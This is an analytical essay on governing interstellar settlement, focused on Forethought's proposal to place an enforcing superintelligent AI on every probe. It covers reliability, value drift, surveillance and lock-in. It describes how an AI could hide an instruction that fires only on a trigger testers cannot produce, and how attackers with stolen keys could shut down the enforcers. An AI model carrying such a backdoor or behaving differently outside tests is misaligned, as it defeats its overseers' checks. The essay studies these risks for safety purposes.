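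Over far greater distances, the expansion of the universe permanently separates headquarters from a rogue AI. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilisation spreads between galaxies at more than about 26 per cent of light speed, signals sent from most of its final volume will never reach the home galaxy. Headquarters could never learn of a rogue AI there, but would also be beyond its reach.

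Distance limits a bad authority too. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* argues that a unified tyranny would be hard to maintain across space. This offers some hope against the permanent tyranny that Bostrom feared, since people who escaped to another star might have years before anyone could follow.

### Whether settlers would solve the problem first

Finnveden doubts that people would settle the galaxy without dealing with a danger they could foresee. He expects interstellar travel to be slow and difficult enough that very capable AI will be developed first, leaving plenty of time to find solutions, provided that people have learned to make such AI safe. Another commenter suggested sending AI guardians with the settlers as one solution. Stone replied that AI might speed up technology more than it improved people's judgement, and that people might launch many ships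 too hastily.

The forecasts that Stone cites suggest there may be time before humans travel to other stars. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for a human interstellar mission and a one-in-four chance of one by 2116. If very capable AI comes first, though, an authority on Earth will have to handle it before any galactic authority exists.

A faster ship launched later could overtake a slow early one. At 1 per cent of light speed, a ship would take 420 years to reach the nearest star. A ship travelling at half the speed of light could leave 411 years later and still arrive first, carrying rules that the slower ship's builders had not thought of. Stone thinks inviting early settlers to join a later system of government would probably work, but he is uncomfortable with the idea and notes that other star systems might be easy to defend. If so, the defences that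 protected settlers from a rogue AI could also keep out the authority.

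## Placing an enforcing AI in every star system

If a central authority is too far away to stop an escalation, settlers could take an enforcer with them. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes this. The paper is from Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the *nightwatchman*, to enforce a short list of rules wherever the probe settles. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

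The proposal grew out of one sentence in a supplement to AI 2040, the scenario that accompanies Plan A. The supplement discusses how people might divide the resources of other stars, and the sentence suggests a nightwatchman to stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought expanded this into a general system of enforcement, and notes that other people had similar ideas earlier. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a version for the Earth that would keep the peace between countries and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Its writer later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered almost the same plan in 2022.

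### How the plan would work

Before any launch, people would have to agree on the rules and on the nightwatchman's design. Forethought suggests they might wait until technology was close to its limits, so that they would know which dangers to guard against. Slow probes, or probes without self-replicating machines, could leave earlier. But the first probe able to win a race for territory or cause a galactic disaster would need a nightwatchman on board, because a colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later.

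On arrival, the nightwatchman would make sure it stayed stronger than anyone else in the system. It would monitor the growth of industry and check each new superintelligent AI, which would have to share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it.

No probe could then leave the colony without a copy of the enforcing AI, so every later settlement would have one too. Departing probes would also have to obey rules against racing. Otherwise settlers might use up much of a star's energy to reach unclaimed territory slightly sooner.

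The universal code would have three main rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The nightwatchman would check how the colony used its computers and other resources, and stop anything that broke the code. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. They might ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with other star systems, and it might collect taxes for shared projects such as defence against aliens. A legitimate authority could send it new rules.

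A colony could build as many powerful AI systems as it wanted, as long as they all obeyed the code and none could defeat the nightwatchman.

### What the nightwatchman could see

A nightwatchman would be hours away from any project in its planetary system, instead of years. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly as long as a nineteenth-century ship took to get from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. A nightwatchman could also interpret a signal, decide what to do and act without consulting anyone.

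An enforcing AI would arrive in a new colony before there was anything to hide, so it could follow every mine and factory from the beginning. Its register of AI chips would start with the contents of one probe, whereas a register on Earth would start with millions of chips that nobody had tracked. Anyone who wanted a secret data centre in the colony would have to divert materials from a supply chain that the AI had always watched.

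The nightwatchman could still have trouble understanding what it saw. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that an AI may not recognise the purpose of a more capable AI's actions. The nightwatchman would therefore have to ban AIs better than itself or keep improving. The proposal for the Earth chooses improvement, so that other AIs can become more capable too, but each improvement could introduce a fault. Waiting until technology reached its limits would avoid this problem, if people could tell when that had happened.

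Speed would matter less than reliability. Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be "100%" reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. It imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems, which makes at least 10^15 systems. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each nightwatchman could have no more than a one in 10^17 chance of ever failing. If only one colony in 1,000 ever tried something forbidden, and tried only once, the nightwatchmen could miss no more than one attempt in 10^14.

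On Earth, a whistleblower or a foreign spy may notice what an inspector missed, and a government can then act. In a colony, the nightwatchman would have made sure that nobody else was strong enough to act, so if it failed, the nearest help would be years away.

### Whether it would stay loyal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution faithful to its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set the institution up and gave it the means to defend itself. They discuss whether this is feasible and say little about how likely people are to do it.

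Random damage to the machines is the easiest threat to handle. Suppose several copies of a program vote on each decision, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making an error. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion votes. With five, it would be wrong about once in 10^17 votes, and each additional pair of copies would cut the error rate by a factor of roughly 300,000.

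Voting helps much less if experience changes all the copies in the same way. A nightwatchman would have to keep learning about its colony, and its values might shift as it learned, as people's do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original version in storage. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers. Fresh copies could also supervise the long-running ones, and the institution could reset those frequently to an earlier, tested state. An institution very afraid of change could ban philosophy that might unsettle its goals.

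Finnveden and colleagues are confident that the goals could be stored and the institution defended, but less certain that every source of drift would be noticed. They think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, an advocate of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years calls it one of the weakest points in his argument.

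Even if Finnveden and colleagues are right, Forethought's plan also needs every nightwatchman to keep working. The institution they describe survives because it has copies in many places and can replace any that it loses, but a nightwatchman that failed in one system might release a disaster before a replacement arrived. Showing that an institution as a whole would probably last is much easier than showing that each of 10^15 separate parts would.

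### New rules that arrive late

A civilisation may discover a new danger after its probes have left. Forethought would let people everywhere vote to add a prohibition, which every nightwatchman would then enforce. If the votes were counted at the centre of a galaxy 100,000 light years across, the proposal would take 50,000 years to reach the edge. The last votes would take another 50,000 years to come back, and the result would take 50,000 more to reach the edge.

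Requiring new rules to come from a central authority could delay the response to a nearby threat. Suppose physicists 1,000 light years from the centre discover a new way to destroy the galaxy. A colony five light years from them could hear about it in five years. But if the colony's nightwatchman accepted new rules only from the centre, it would have to wait about 2,000 years for the news to reach the centre and a new rule to come back.

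Other colonies might make the same discovery in the meantime. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. If the warning took 40,000 years to reach a typical colony, about 3,900 would discover the danger before the warning arrived. Nightwatchmen could be allowed to ban new dangers on their own judgement, but they would then enforce more than a short, agreed list.

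Forethought expects such updates to be unnecessary, because people will probably have learned which disasters are physically possible before they leave the solar system. Without updates, a wrong answer at the start would be very hard to correct, and eventually no update could reach the most distant settlements.

Updates could also be a way to attack the system. Someone who captured the centre, or stole the keys that prove a message is genuine, could order every nightwatchman to switch itself off. A warning sent a year later would reach every star a year too late. A nightwatchman at the nearest star would wait 8.4 years for a reply if it asked whether the order was real. The nightwatchmen could hold every new rule for a century before applying it, which would give a warning time to arrive, but this would also delay genuine emergency rules by a century.

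### One design or many

If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single bug could affect all of them. Forethought suggests using very different designs that enforce the same rules. But it accepts that more designs make it more likely that at least one is faulty, and one faulty design might let a colony destroy everyone.

Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a flaw always leads to failure. The chance that all *k* designs are flawed is then 0.01^*k*. Forethought does not discuss the arrangement in the last row of the table.

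| Arrangement | At least one system loses its protection | Every system loses its protection |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| 10 designs, each in a tenth of the systems | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 designs, each in a hundredth of the systems | 63% | practically never |
| The same three designs together in every system, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The best choice among the first three rows depends on how far a disaster can spread. If a failure ruins only the system where it happens, the expected number of lost systems is the same in all three, and using varied designs prevents the loss of every system at once. If one colony could trigger vacuum decay, a single failure anywhere would be enough to destroy them all, so one design would be safest.

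Putting several designs in each system does better on both counts. The proposal for the Earth includes a similar arrangement, in which an American and a Chinese night watchman would oversee each other if neither country trusted a shared one. It also suggests separate AIs for choosing an action, checking that the rules allow it and carrying it out.

The 0.03 per cent figure assumes that the three designs have unrelated faults. If there were also a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake common to all three, such as an error in physics that every designer believed, the total would be about 0.13 per cent. A faulty superintelligence might also attack the other two instead of being outvoted.

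If any one of the three could block an action, a forbidden project would get through only if all three were flawed, a one-in-a-million chance. But there would be about a 3 per cent chance that at least one was flawed, and it might block things the colonists had every right to do.

### Rules that nobody can undo

Forethought calls its plan a "lock-in event", meaning it could permanently settle part of the future. If the code covered too much or was too hard to change, it could stop moral progress. If it covered too little or was too easy to change, people could get around it or rewrite it for their own purposes.

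Even a short code contains disputed choices. A rule to respect property, for example, requires someone to decide who owns the galaxies, and the nightwatchmen would enforce whatever was decided with overwhelming force. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that AI 2040 would let people sell their claims to space, so those who were rich when advanced AI arrived could end up owning much more of the universe for ever. The essay suggests making shares unsellable, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years at first. According to the essay, the supplement also considers releasing resources gradually, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium.

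The other rules need definitions too. A reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* notes that, according to the supplement, even a superintelligence might have to think hard about exactly what counts as torture or slavery. A nightwatchman could allow terrible suffering if its definitions are too narrow, or forbid harmless ways of life if they are too broad.

Forethought's main answer is to decide on the code only after careful reflection. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* would rather experiment inside the solar system first, by giving people ten times their present resources, seeing what went wrong and repeating. Such trials could reveal bad rules while people could still change them, but could not reveal faults that take a million years to appear.

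The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, because a disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to the rest. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under a nightwatchman. But no nightwatchman would remain to stop a cruel civilisation from causing suffering in its own galaxy.

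Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about governing space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Postponing the launch fits that advice, but a nightwatchman that retires after many billions of years would barely count as temporary.

### Surveillance and self-government

Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, but hopes it could leave individuals alone. Enforcement could vary with the danger. A few people avoiding their galactic taxes would do little harm, but monitoring for vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough.

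Watching only heavy industry would be enough if a dangerous AI needed factories to threaten anyone, but it might be able to attack without them by exploiting a weakness in the nightwatchman's software. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about this kind of attack, because a hack that would do limited damage among many independent powers might disable a single dominant one. A nightwatchman guarding against such an attack would have reason to inspect small computers as well.

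A galactic authority could probably afford to place an enforcing AI in every star system. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI of human ability to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight AI chips that could perhaps match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for constant surveillance. They cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one more decade at the faster rate, surveillance would cost about $290 per person a year.

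Many people would object even if the nightwatchman never abused what it learned. Forethought accepts that its plan is incompatible with some ideas of freedom, privacy and self-determination. Settlers' descendants would live under a power they had not chosen and could not remove. They couldn't escape by moving to another star, because every ship would carry a copy of the nightwatchman.

Forethought replies that other ways to prevent a catastrophe would leave people less freedom. For example, a wise AI might make all the important decisions in each system, or machines might fill the universe with matter arranged to produce pleasure. Forethought thinks its plan may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to keep everyone safe. Whether it is depends on how dangerous one colony can be to the others. If neighbours could contain a rogue AI and no one could trigger vacuum decay, the case for the plan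 would rest mainly on preventing wasteful races for territory and suffering inside colonies that outsiders couldn't reach.

### Whether anyone could guarantee a narrow remit

A nightwatchman strong enough to stop any forbidden project could also enforce rules that nobody had agreed to. Forethought says people shouldn't trust any present government with such power, since technology for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that are provably secure and have precisely defined powers. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

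A mathematical proof could show at most that the nightwatchman would follow its written rules, not that those rules correctly described property or suffering. People would also have to trust whoever wrote the rules. Under the proposal for Earth, the major powers would agree on a written description of the AI's duties, then watch its training closely enough to make sure nobody had hidden other instructions in it. One commenter doubts that governments would accept an impartial AI judge even then, because powerful states have rarely deferred to human judges.

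Testing could miss a hidden instruction that is triggered by a signal the AI can easily recognise but testers practically could not produce. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the two factors of an enormous number. An AI could behave perfectly in every test and change its behaviour only when someone showed it those factors. Tools for reading an AI's internal workings might reveal the instruction, and Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend enough could make its AI highly transparent. They also suggest supervising the AI whenever such an unprecedented signal appears, but in a distant colony the supervisors would be other AIs from the same probe.

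The nightwatchman would be a superintelligence, so people would have to build at least one safely before they could send any to other star systems. The plan could therefore protect later settlements, but it could not protect Earth from the first dangerous AI.
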